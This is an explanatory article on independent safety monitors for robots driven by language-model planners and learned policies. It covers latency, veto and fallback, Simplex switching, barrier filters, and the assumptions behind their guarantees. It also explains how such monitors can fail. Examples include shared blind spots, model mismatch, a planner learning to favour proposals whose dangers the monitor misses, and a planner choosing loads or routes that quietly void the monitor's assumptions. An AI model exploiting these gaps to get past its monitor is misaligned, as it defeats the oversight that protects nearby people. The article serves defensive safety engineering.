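# Independent safety monitors that can stop AI-controlled robots

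## A robot's planner and the monitor that can stop it

An independent safety monitor watches a robot while it runs and can keep a command from reaching the motors. It works separately from the software that plans the robot's actions. Simple versions have existed for a long time. On many driverless factory carts, for example, a laser scanner stops the drive when something comes too close. More recently, language models and other learned systems have begun to direct some robots, and nobody can check in advance everything such a system might do.

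Suppose a language model directs a warehouse robot that carries goods down an aisle it shares with people. The robot travels at 2 m/s, a slow jog, and can brake at 2 m/s². Once the brakes engage, it takes v/a = 1 second and v²/2a = 1 metre to stop. Every second of delay before they engage adds 2 metres.

### From instruction to motor

Suppose the shift supervisor types, "Take this tote to packing station 6, and stay out of aisle A for the next half hour." The instruction goes first to the planner, which turns a goal into steps. Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026) built a very similar system in *Natural-Language to Nav2*. Their language model converts the instruction into a structured record of where to go, which zones to pass through, which to keep closed and for how long, and how much room to leave around people. It picks places from a list of registered names, so it never has to generate coordinates.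 The conversion took 1.7 to 3.0 seconds on average, depending on the model. The language model then plays no part in driving the robot until the next instruction.

The executor turns the steps into motor commands. In this case it is Nav2, conventional open-source software that navigates wheeled robots by searching a map for a route and then following it. Nav2 also calls its route search a "planner", but in this section the word means only the component that sets the steps, which is the language model here. By default, the route search runs once a second (Nav2, *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough*), and the path follower issues a new speed and turning command 20 times a second (Nav2, *Controller Server*).

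The motor controller sits below the executor, in the drive electronics. Its speed loop compares the motor's measured speed with the commanded speed and raises or lowers the target current. Inside that loop, a faster current loop adjusts the voltage to reach the target. The construction robot in *Tripody* (2026) runs its speed loop at 5 kHz and its current loop at 15 kHz. The two-armed robot in *AthenaZero* (2026) runs its current loop at 16 kHz. These rates give the order of magnitude for a warehouse cart, though neither robot is one.

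| Layer | What it puts out | How often | Distance covered meanwhile at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (language model) | destination and rules | once per instruction, taking 1.7–3.0 s | 3.4–6 m |
| Executor, route search | path across the map | 1 Hz | 2 m |
| Executor, path following | speed and turning command | 20 Hz | 10 cm |
| Motor controller, speed loop | current to aim for | about 5 kHz | 0.4 mm |
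| Motor controller, current loop | voltage on the motor | about 15 kHz | 0.13 mm |

Typing "stop, there's someone in the aisle" would be a poor way to stop this robot, because it would travel at least 3.4 metres before the language model produced any output. Chae and colleagues' robots were much slower, moving at 0.44 m/s in simulation and 0.22 m/s on a real floor. With the example robot's brakes, they would stop in about 5 cm and 1 cm. A delay that does no harm in such a test can matter a great deal at 2 m/s.

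The layers run at such different rates because fast feedback tolerates less delay than slow feedback. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) explains that a delay Δ in a control loop adds a phase lag of ωΔ at angular frequency ω. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the correction for a wobble of one cycle per second lags by a tolerable 18 degrees, but at ten cycles per second it lags by 180 degrees and pushes in exactly the wrong direction. Fast corrections therefore stay close to the hardware, while slow reasoning can run elsewhere.

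Other robots divide the work in the same way but at different rates. The four-legged robot in *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues, 2026) runs its language-model planner at about 1 Hz, its learned movement policy at 50 Hz and its joint controller at 200 Hz. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), a learned policy at 50 Hz feeds a 1 kHz torque loop on a robot arm.

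### What a language model or a learned executor changes

A language-model planner accepts any sentence, and its wrong plans tend to look like good ones. Chae and colleagues tested four models on 150 commands. Each model got between 107 and 142 right, but between 3 and 20 wrong records per model passed all the format checks and were accepted. Of the 40 wrong records accepted across the four models, six left out a closed zone or a person-avoidance rule that the operator had asked for. Nothing in such a record looks odd, because the rule is simply missing. A keyword parser tested for comparison got 44 commands right and let 101 wrong records through.

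These were small models that run on a single workstation. Larger models also make such errors, but fewer of them. *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (Lee, Park and Kim, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, both since overtaken by newer releases, picked destinations for a simulated warehouse robot. When asked for the smallest room, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrongly in 4 of 30 trials and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 30, in some cases because the model mistook a corridor for a room. Both models chose correctly every time when asked for the fire extinguisher.

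A robot can also fail at a task when its plan is correct. Jetti and colleagues' planner chose the right sequence of skills in 44 of 45 trials on the real robot, but the robot completed the task in only 34. A check on the sequence of skills would therefore have missed at least ten failures.

The executor can also be a learned model. A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions, without a route or path that anyone could inspect. VLAs are also slow for their job. According to *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), reactive control needs 20 to 50 updates a second, and a standard VLA runs a model with billions of parameters for each update, although the meaning of a scene changes only about once a second.

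One remedy is for the model to produce actions in batches. The arm in *StairVLA* (2026) carries out its batch at 8 or 20 actions a second, then waits for the next. *Physical AI* points out that carrying out predicted actions quickly is different from reacting quickly. If the warehouse robot worked through a one-second batch without looking again, it would drive 2 metres based on an old picture of the aisle.

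Another remedy is to split the model into a slow part that interprets the scene and a fast part that acts. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) reports that HiRT, which does this, raised success on tasks with moving objects from 48% to 75% while doing about as well as before on static ones.

The humanoid maker Figure has taken the split furthest. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a slow model that handles language and scenes, a faster one that turns camera images and other sensor readings into joint targets at 200 Hz, and a learned controller that handles balance and contact at 1 kHz. The learned controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure showed the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher but, as The Decoder noted in *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, gave no error rates or number of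 attempts. The slow model passes its goals down as internal vectors instead of sentences, so a monitor has no written plan to check, though it can still check the joint commands and the robot's state.

### Monitor, veto and fallback

A monitor is a separate component that checks the other components' proposals, or the robot's state, while the robot runs. A proposal is a plan, step or command that the monitor has not yet approved. A veto is the monitor's power to keep a proposal from reaching the motors, regardless of what the planner outputs. Refusing a command does not by itself stop a robot that is already moving, so every veto needs a fallback, which is the behaviour that takes over afterwards, such as braking, holding still or, for a legged robot, sitting down.

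*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety layer as one that every plan and command must pass through before reaching the hardware. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design, in which a monitor watches the learned controller and a simpler, verified controller can take over. Both papers argue for their designs but do not test them.

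A monitor can veto a robot's actions at several points in the stack. When it checks the plan, it has seconds to decide and the most context. If any field in a mission record fails a check, Chae and colleagues' software rejects the whole record without trying to repair it and keeps the previous mission in force. It rejected all 37 deliberately broken inputs in their test, but it cannot catch a well-formed record that is missing a rule.

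A veto on each step can account for changes since the robot set off. Jetti and colleagues' planner writes out all the remaining steps, but the robot carries out only the first before the planner runs again on the updated scene, and a monitor could check every step at that point. Any refusal also has to be reported to whoever issued the step. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated run in which the component that assembles formations refused to proceed because one robot was 1.97 m from its slot, against a tolerance of 0.5 m. The executor received no sign of this until the step timed out.

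A monitor that checks motor commands has only milliseconds to stop one. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* takes each speed command from the path follower and passes it on, scales it down or replaces it with a stop. An engineer draws zones around the robot, and if more than a set number of sensor points fall inside the stop zone, the robot stops. The monitor reads the sensor data directly, without going through the map or the route search. Processing takes about 5 milliseconds for a small laser scan and up to about 20 for a 3D point cloud, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 1 to 4 cm. Many robots also have a cruder safeguard at this level. AthenaZero's software, for example, caps positions, speeds and torques before they reach the drives, which protects the hardware but doesn't account for whether a person is in the way.

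A rule that constrains a robot's plan does not necessarily constrain its motor commands. In Chae and colleagues' system, the route search accounts for closed zones, but the path follower uses a separate local map that does not include them. A robot swerving around an obstacle could therefore cut into aisle A without breaking any rule the path follower has been given.

The last place a monitor can intervene is the power supply. Cutting power to the motors works even when every computer on the robot has crashed, but the result depends on the robot's body. A cart with spring-loaded brakes stops, while a walking robot falls over. Safety standards therefore distinguish stops that cut power immediately from stops that brake the robot before cutting power.

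A monitor that vetoes commands closer to the motors covers more of the robot's behavior but has less information about the situation. For example, the command "forward at 1 m/s" is the same whether the aisle ahead is open or closed for restocking. Kim and colleagues therefore want one check that can block the plan and another that can block the motor command. In their example, a filter on physical motion cannot detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous, while a model that could detect this is too slow to prevent a collision.

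### What a veto is not

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous instructions, and this improves its usual behaviour. But safety training cannot act as a veto because, as Kim and colleagues argue, it puts no barrier between the model's decision and the hardware. If the training fails, nothing else stops the robot from carrying out a dangerous decision.

Asking the model to criticise its own plan has a related weakness, because whatever led it to misread the instruction may also lead it to approve the misreading. Chae and colleagues tested models on 100 self-contradictory instructions, such as one that requires and forbids the same zone. The weakest model flagged only 45, while the full acceptance process, which includes fixed checks outside the model, blocked 96. The strongest model flagged all 100, so the outside checks could not improve on its result for that set. Even a model that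 catches every error cannot block a plan unless another component is required to act on its verdict.

An alarm detects a hazard but does not change the robot's motion. Nav2's Collision Monitor changes the speed command. Its Collision Detector monitors zones in much the same way, but only publishes a message that another program can use to flash a light or sound a buzzer.

An emergency-stop button can stop the robot, often by cutting its power, but a person has to decide when to press it. If that person needs one second to notice the danger and reach the button, the warehouse robot travels 2 metres before it starts braking and 3 metres before it stops. The button is still worth having for hazards that nobody thought to program for.

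### How reliable a stop has to be

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that sets and checks how reliably a protective function must work. The more severe and likely the injury, the rarer the function's dangerous failures must be. A safety integrity level (SIL), from the standard IEC 61508, grades a protective function from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. A performance level (PL), from the machinery standard ISO 13849, grades a safety function of a machine's control system from a to e, with e the strictest. Either grade applies only to the function as specified. A scanner stop with a high grade will still let the robot drive through a closed aisle, because it was not designed to keep the robot out of closed aisles. Nav2's Collision Monitor has no grade. According to its documentation, it runs on an ordinary processor with any kind of sensor and provides no hard real-time safety certification.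 A warehouse robot that relied on it alone would have a working veto with an unknown failure rate.

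## When a monitor must step in and how it takes over

A monitor has to act before the robot breaks a rule, because braking takes distance. Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 2 m/s and needs 1 metre to stop. If a pallet is 0.5 metres ahead, it is already too late for any command to prevent the collision.

### The constraint set and the safe set

A robot's state here means its position and speed together. The constraint set contains every state in which the robot is breaking no safety rule at that moment. The safe set contains only the states from which it can keep the rules for all later time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on runtime assurance, which means keeping an unverified controller safe by checking its output during operation and replacing it when necessary. In their example, a car is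 two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall, but it has already left the safe set because it can no longer avoid the crash.

For the warehouse robot, the rule "don't hit the obstacle" gives the constraint set d ≥ 0, where d is the distance to the obstacle. The safe set is smaller, because the robot also needs room to stop:

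h = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

Here v is the robot's speed, a is the deceleration its brakes can produce, and h is the distance left after a full stop. At 2 m/s with brakes of 2 m/s², a robot 0.5 metres from the pallet has h = −0.5 m. At 1 m/s it would need 0.25 metres to stop, so the same position would be safe.

Under full braking, h stays constant because the robot's stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance it has left. A robot that starts braking with h ≥ 0 therefore stays in the safe set until it stops. Control engineers call such a set forward invariant. This property means a monitor only has to check the current value of h to determine whether full braking would keep the robot in the safe set from then on.

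The safe set depends on the robot's body as well as on the rules. If a wet floor halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 2 metres and the safe set shrinks, although the constraint set stays the same.

It is easy to find a safe set, but hard to find one large enough for the robot to work in. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that a robot that never moves will never drive into anything. The largest possible safe set contains every state from which at least one controller could keep the robot safe. A monitor with an exact description of this set would need to override only the commands that lead out of it.

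### What a delay costs

The calculation so far assumes that the brakes engage instantly. If τ seconds pass between the moment an obstacle comes into view and the moment the brakes engage, the robot keeps driving for that time and needs

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a).

The delay τ includes the sensor's scan, the processing, the decision, the message to the drives and the mechanical response of the brakes. If τ is 0.2 seconds, the robot needs 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres to stop. If the monitor is a large model that processes each camera image slowly enough to raise τ to 1.5 seconds, the robot needs 3.0 + 1.0 = 4.0 metres, and it covers three quarters of that distance before the brakes take effect.

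A slow monitor cannot protect a robot that is moving fast, however accurate the monitor is. If the robot can see only 1.4 metres ahead at a blind corner, a monitor with a delay of 1.5 seconds can protect it only at speeds up to about 0.8 m/s. The monitor could still check the robot's plan before the robot sets off.

A person walking towards the robot also closes the gap. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, and someone approaching at 1.5 m/s covers 1.8 metres in that time. This raises the required distance from 1.4 to 3.2 metres. The size of any stop zone an engineer draws for Nav2's Collision Monitor implies estimates of all these quantities, even if the engineer never worked them out.

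### The Simplex architecture

Most monitors that take over from an unverified controller follow a pattern called Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. It grew out of their work on radar and feedback control, published in 1992 and 1993, and was not designed with artificial intelligence in mind. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted to help factories that were afraid to change their control software. In one of their anecdotes, a research department demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install it because the last code change had shut the whole process down.

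The usual protection at the time was to run the same software on several computers and follow the majority. This guards against a broken computer but makes upgrades awkward. If one computer out of three gets the new version, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If two get it and it contains a bug, their faulty commands override the correct ones. Sha and colleagues instead allowed the controllers to give different commands, as long as each kept the machine within agreed limits. A trusted safety unit could sit between the new software and the devices.

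The demonstration used an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. According to the report, their changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

A Simplex monitor on the warehouse robot would go through these steps 20 times a second:

1. The executor, which nobody has verified, proposes a command such as "continue at 2 m/s".
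2. The monitor predicts the state in which that command would leave the robot one control period later. In this case, the robot would be 10 cm further on at the same speed.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the robot safe from there. The backup here is simply full braking.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If it couldn't, the switching logic discards the command and gives control to the backup.

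If the brakes engage instantly, the monitor lets the robot continue at 1.1 metres from the pallet, because the robot will still have 1.0 metre left, which is enough to stop. At 1.0 metre, the monitor rejects the same command, and the robot brakes and stops with its bumper against the pallet. Real designs add a buffer because this leaves no margin.

At each step, if the backup can save the robot from its current state, the monitor accepts only commands after which the backup can still save it. If no such command arrives, the backup takes over from a state it can handle.

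The monitor can carry out these steps without determining whether the command was a good one. Sha explains the idea with sorting in a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is verified. The engineer can run the fast program, check that its output is in order, and use the slow program if the check fails or time runs out. With a robot, a monitor may be unable to check whether a command is correct, but it can often check whether the robot could recover from it. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The main controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within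 the range that the secondary one could handle.

The Simplex architecture is still in use. For example, it is the runtime layer in Zheng and colleagues' design for robots and vehicles that use foundation models.

### Two ways to decide the switch

The procedure works only if the monitor can determine in step 3 whether the backup would succeed. Engineers can work this out in advance, or the monitor can simulate it while the robot runs.

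Engineers can compute the set of safe states in advance, so that the monitor only has to check whether the predicted state is in it. For a cart approaching a pallet, the formula above defines this set. For a machine with many joints, the set may be impossible to compute, and engineers often settle for a much smaller one. The monitor then intervenes in some states that are actually safe.

The monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. It allows the command if the simulated robot breaks no rule on the way and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still in a clear spot. Safe states vary from robot to robot. A fixed-wing aircraft, for example, can't stop in the air. A US Air Force system that pulls F-16s up before they hit the ground uses this method.

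A simulation works better in a changing environment, because the engineer updates the model instead of recomputing the whole region. Another advantage, which Hobbs and colleagues describe, is that the backup controller itself needs no proof. If it fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the robot can follow the last one that passed the check. However, prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the manoeuvre, and a simulation that checks separate points in time can miss a violation between them.

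Most practical designs combine a precomputed region with simulation. A larger region allows a shorter simulation, because the simulated robot reaches it sooner. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compute a separate recovery region in advance for each range of path curvature, and the running monitor combines only the regions that apply to the stretch of path ahead. This leaves the robot more room than a single region that has to be valid for every curve. Each backup configuration took about 100 minutes to analyse on a laptop. Over 81,749 decisions, the check on the robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

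A backup controller must also recover quickly enough. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, argue that existing design methods guarantee safety only eventually and within a small region. Their method takes a recovery deadline as an input and searches for the largest region in which the backup can meet it. They apply it to systems that behave almost linearly around an operating point, a much simpler setting than a robot arm in a cluttered kitchen.

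### Filtering with a control barrier function

A Simplex switch either accepts a command or throws it away. A safety filter can change the command just enough to make it acceptable. A common way to build one uses a control barrier function. This is a function like h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, together with a limit on how quickly the robot may use up its margin:

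dh/dt ≥ −γh

The engineer chooses the rate constant γ. With γ = 1 per second, a robot with a 0.5-metre margin may use it up at no more than 0.5 m/s. The permitted rate shrinks with the margin, so the margin never falls below zero.

To turn this into a limit on the command, let u be the robot's acceleration, with negative values for braking. The distance d shrinks at rate v, while the stopping distance v²/(2a) changes at rate vu/a. This gives

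dh/dt = −v − vu/a,

and putting it into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

Suppose the pallet comes into view at 1.5 metres while the robot is driving at 2 m/s. The margin h is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 metres. With γ = 1, the filter allows u ≤ 2 × (0.5/2 − 1) = −1.5, so the robot must brake at 1.5 m/s² or harder. If the executor has proposed braking at 1.8 m/s², the filter does not change the command. A Simplex switch would not yet take over, because full braking can stop the robot in time until 1.0 metre remains. The 0.2-second delay from earlier would raise that limit only to 1.4 metres.

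The version of h with the stopping distance has two properties the filter needs. The command u appears in dh/dt, and the required braking never exceeds a, the most the brakes can give, as long as h ≥ 0. The distance d alone lacks the first property. Its rate of change is −v, and no command can change the speed instantly, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. For more complicated robots, finding a function with both properties is usually the hard part.

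When a command has several components, such as the motion of an arm in three dimensions, the filter searches for the permitted command closest to the proposed one. This lets an arm slide around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. For many robots, this search is a small, standard optimisation problem. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, put such a filter between a VLA and a robot arm, with five ellipsoids representing the gripper, wrist and forearm. The filter finished within 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cases on an ordinary processor, while each call to the VLA took 177 milliseconds even after optimisation.

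### Switching and filtering compared

The difference is clearest when the warehouse robot approaches the pallet from 3 metres away and the executor never proposes to slow down. The figures below assume instant brakes, no buffer and γ = 1.

| | Simplex switch | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which slowing begins | 1.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Hardest braking | 2 m/s² | about 1 m/s² |
| Situation 2 seconds after the 3-metre mark | standing at the pallet | 0.3 m away, moving at 0.4 m/s |

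The switch goes from no braking to full braking in one control period, which could topple a tall load. The filter slows the robot earlier, while there is still plenty of room. An engineer can make it slow the robot later by raising γ. Slowing begins at v²/(2a) + v/γ, which is 3.0 metres for γ = 1 but 1.2 metres for γ = 10. As γ grows, the filter behaves more like the switch.

Hobbs and colleagues ran a very similar comparison in simulation and also found the filters slightly more cautious. A switch can be more restrictive, though. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function (2025)* reports a test on a real robot arm whose camera-driven policy always lifted a bag and spilled it. With a switching filter, the arm lifted the bag the least, but the filter also allowed very little harmless movement along the table.

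The sources disagree about chatter, which is rapid flicking between commands. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switches and write that smooth filters remove it. Jäger and colleagues list it as a weakness of barrier filters, but they cite earlier work and did not test a filter themselves.

A simple switch between the monitor and the executor will chatter, or alternate rapidly, if the robot brakes slightly harder than modeled. If it brakes at 2.2 m/s² instead of the modeled 2 m/s², about 0.4 seconds of braking creates enough spare distance for one more control period of driving. The monitor hands control back, the executor uses up the spare distance, and the monitor brakes again. To prevent this, the monitor can wait for a comfortable margin before returning control, or use a latched stop, which stays in force until a stated condition is met.

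A barrier filter produces a smooth command if its measurements are smooth, but sensors are noisy. Whether this noise makes the command chatter depends heavily on how the filter is tuned. In the warehouse example at 2 m/s, a 5 cm error in the measured distance changes the filter's limit by 0.05 m/s² when γ = 1 and by 0.5 m/s² when γ = 10. The larger change would make the robot jerk noticeably as the reading fluctuates.

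Both methods depend on an accurate model, but an error in the model doesn't always affect them equally. Suppose worn brakes can produce only 1.5 m/s² and nobody has updated the monitor. The robot with the switch starts braking at 1.0 metre, as before, and hits the pallet at 1 m/s. The robot with the filter brakes at no more than about 1 m/s² during its gradual approach, so it stops in time. This advantage disappears if the obstacle first comes into view at 1.1 metres, because with worn brakes neither robot can stop from full speed in less than 1.33 metres.

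### A learned controller behind a Simplex switch

Jäger and colleagues tested their system on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a path, as if it were driving along a sidewalk. The backups were two versions of a simple geometric path follower, one that drove at up to 1.0 m/s and one that drove at up to 1.5 m/s. The slower version could recover from more situations.

The experimenters tested the monitor with a deliberately faulty controller before they let a learned one drive. The faulty controller followed the path normally until the experimenters reversed its steering, and the monitor then had to detect that recovery was about to become impossible. They varied how far ahead the monitor predicted the effect of a command, measured in steps of 0.05 seconds, before it checked whether a backup could still recover.

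In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis, one step was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path in 4,000 runs. With both backups, the monitor also let the faulty controller drive slightly longer, intervening at an average deviation of 0.44 metres, compared with 0.39 or 0.41 with a single backup.

The result did not hold on the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation across all configurations at each prediction length. The limit was 1 metre, and the last two columns come from circular tracks.

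| Prediction | Matching simulation | Simulation with wheel slip and noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | not run | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | not run | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | not run | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor lag and acceleration limits, each of which makes a real recovery start later or take longer than the analysis assumes. Predicting further ahead compensates by making the monitor intervene earlier. But predicting 10 steps ahead, which had looked sufficient in the more realistic simulation, led to three violations on the real robot when it used both backups. Only 15 steps kept every configuration within the limit.

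The learned controller was a neural network trained to imitate a person driving the robot. It drove an outdoor urban test track three times, with a prediction of 12 steps. The monitor intervened about once per run, for 1.05 seconds at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. These counts exclude interventions at the start and end of the track, which the paper attributes to breaks in the path.

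This evidence is limited. Three runs with about one intervention each can't establish a failure rate, and the paper reports no runs of the network alone, so we can't tell whether the robot would have left the sidewalk without the monitor. The 12-step setting also lies between one that failed and one that worked. The fault tests are more informative because they forced the monitor to act dozens of times, and they show how much a robot's behavior can differ from what a proof predicts.

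### Does the guarantee hold for every controller?

Hobbs and colleagues write that a properly assured monitor keeps the system safe for all time, regardless of the controller it supervises. This is correct in the sense that the step-by-step argument for Simplex doesn't depend on where a proposal came from, so it covers a language model, a buggy program and a person typing at random. Developers can therefore retrain a policy every week without repeating the safety proof.

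The argument does use many facts about everything else, however, and each of them can be false in a warehouse.

| What the proof assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The robot starts inside the safe set | Someone steps out from behind a shelf 0.8 m ahead |
| The brakes work as modelled | The floor is wet |
| The monitor knows the true distance and speed | The scanner misses a glass door |
| Hazards move no faster than assumed | A forklift comes round the corner |
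| The rules cover the hazard | The aisle is closed but physically empty |
| The monitor and backup run on time | The executor takes up all of a shared processor |
| No command can go around the monitor | Another program writes directly to the motors |

For the items about computing, Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, that the backup runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the design is meant to tolerate. The items about the physical world are harder to verify because they depend on where the robot is working that day.

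The planner also partly controls whether some of the monitor's assumptions hold. If it tells the robot to carry a heavier load, the stopping distance may grow, and if it chooses a route past blind corners, people will appear at shorter range. So the claim "whatever the controller is" holds only for controllers that cannot make the monitor's assumptions false, and a planner that chooses loads and routes can do so without issuing any command that looks dangerous. The monitor would need to measure the load itself or assume the heaviest one.

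Agarwal's paper lists the assumptions behind its guarantee, including a stationary hazard, exact knowledge of the robot's state and of the shapes involved, and a safe starting state. It acknowledges that the working system relaxes some of these assumptions, because it estimates the hazard's shape from camera images and updates the hazard's position only every fifth control step. The filter also doesn't protect the elbow or upper arm. If the optimisation has no solution, the VLA's original command goes to the arm uncorrected.

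The filter reduced collisions from 66% to 27% in 3,744 simulated episodes, most of them with a moving hazard. A physical robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The improvement is large, but it doesn't guarantee safety, and Agarwal presents the reduction as an experimental result.

Engineers can make the proof more robust by allowing for errors. If the deceleration on a warehouse floor varies between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², the monitor should assume 1.5 and start braking at 1.33 metres. More general methods add a bounded disturbance to the model and require the filter's command to be safe for every disturbance within the bounds. The robot then runs somewhat slower every day to cover conditions that may be rare, and an error outside the bounds still invalidates the proof. Hsu and colleagues point out that such guarantees only state conditions under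 which a particular kind of failure will not happen, in response to the complaint that the guarantees promise "absolute safety". On this view, the conditions are part of the guarantee, and the operator has to keep the robot within them.

Even a perfect safety guarantee doesn't ensure that the robot finishes its job, which still depends on the controller. When a filter pushes a learned policy off its usual path, the policy may reach situations that were absent from its training and produce useless commands. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by including some training demonstrations that curved or went off to one side, while keeping the total number the same. On a real arm with obstacles in the way, policies trained this way completed the task without a collision in up to 90% of runs, compared with 0% for policies trained only on direct paths. Without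 such training, a policy may keep proposing the same blocked movement, which the monitor must judge correctly each time.

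## What makes a monitor independent

A monitor is useful only if it still works when the planner has failed. Suppose the warehouse robot's laser scanner misses a glass door. If the navigation software and the monitor both rely on that scanner, the robot will hit the door, even if engineers have verified the monitor carefully. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because one fault or blind spot makes both components fail.

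### Seven kinds of independence

A monitor can be independent in some ways and not in others. The examples below use the warehouse robot.

| What is separate | A failure this prevents | A failure this does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | The planner freezes its computer, and the monitor's computer still stops the robot | Both computers work correctly on a scan that lacks the glass door |
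| Power and clock | A voltage drop resets the main computer while the monitor keeps running | A bad software update crashes both |
| Sensors | Dust covers the navigation camera, but the monitor's scanner detects the pallet | Thick smoke blinds the camera and the scanner |
| Information | The planner drops the rule about aisle A, but the monitor reads closures from the warehouse's own records | Someone entered the wrong aisle in those records |
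| Software design | The planner's distance calculation has a bug that the monitor's separately written one lacks | Both programs follow a specification that underestimates how fast forklifts drive |
| Training data | The planner never saw people crouching during training, but the monitor did | Neither saw a person lying on the floor |
| Team | An outside team questions the developers' belief that forklifts never use the aisle | Both teams trust a site survey that left out a doorway |

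ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), guidance from the UK's nuclear regulator, defines redundancy as having several components that can each do the job. Diversity means that they differ in ways that make a shared failure less likely, and segregation means that distance or a barrier keeps them apart. ONR does not accept identical copies alone as proof of redundancy. In its example, a plant has two parallel lines of pressure-relief valves. The extra valves should make a failure to open less likely, but they also add chances for a valve to open when it shouldn't. Using different types of valve reduces the risk of a shared failure. Similarly, each extra monitor adds its own false stops.

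A monitor's information is hard to separate from the planner's because the monitor needs to know something about the task to judge a plan. Giving a language model only the finished plan might keep it from adopting a mistake in the planner's reasoning, but there is little evidence that this helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had the model that wrote the material review it, either in the same session or in a new one without the earlier conversation. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 27.1% in the same session and 28.6% in a new one. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The study is also small, and Song excluded one run because its records might not have been raw model output.

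Kim and colleagues ask that the monitor share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedure with the models it checks, and as little training data as possible. They would also like planners to learn to avoid proposals that the monitor tends to reject. This would prevent many pointless vetoes, but it conflicts with independence because it rewards any proposal the monitor lets through, including dangerous ones it fails to recognise. The planner could therefore learn to favour proposals whose dangers the monitor misses.

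### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose the planner and the monitor each miss a hazard with probability 0.001. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. For a robot that meets 100 hazards a day, that would happen about once in 27 years.

Now suppose a tenth of each component's misses have a cause that affects both. Engineers often calculate this with the beta model, in which β is the share of failures that have a common cause. IGEM, the professional body for gas engineers, applies the basic version to a pair of redundant items where the accident happens only if both fail. The planner and monitor fit that description:

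P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. With β = 0.1, this gives 0.0001 + 0.0009² = 0.0001008, or about one in 9,900. The same robot would now have a joint miss every 99 days.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Both miss | At 100 hazards a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | every 27 years |
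| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | every 14 years |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | every 2.5 years |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | every 99 days |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | every 20 days |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | every 10 days |

At β = 10%, shared causes account for more than 99% of the joint misses. Making the monitor's separate misses ten times rarer would therefore reduce the joint rate by less than 1%, while halving the misses from shared causes would reduce it by about half. Adding a third component with the same blind spot would hardly help. For this reason, ONR tells inspectors to expect a common-cause cut-off, a limit on how much reliability a designer may claim from adding redundant systems.

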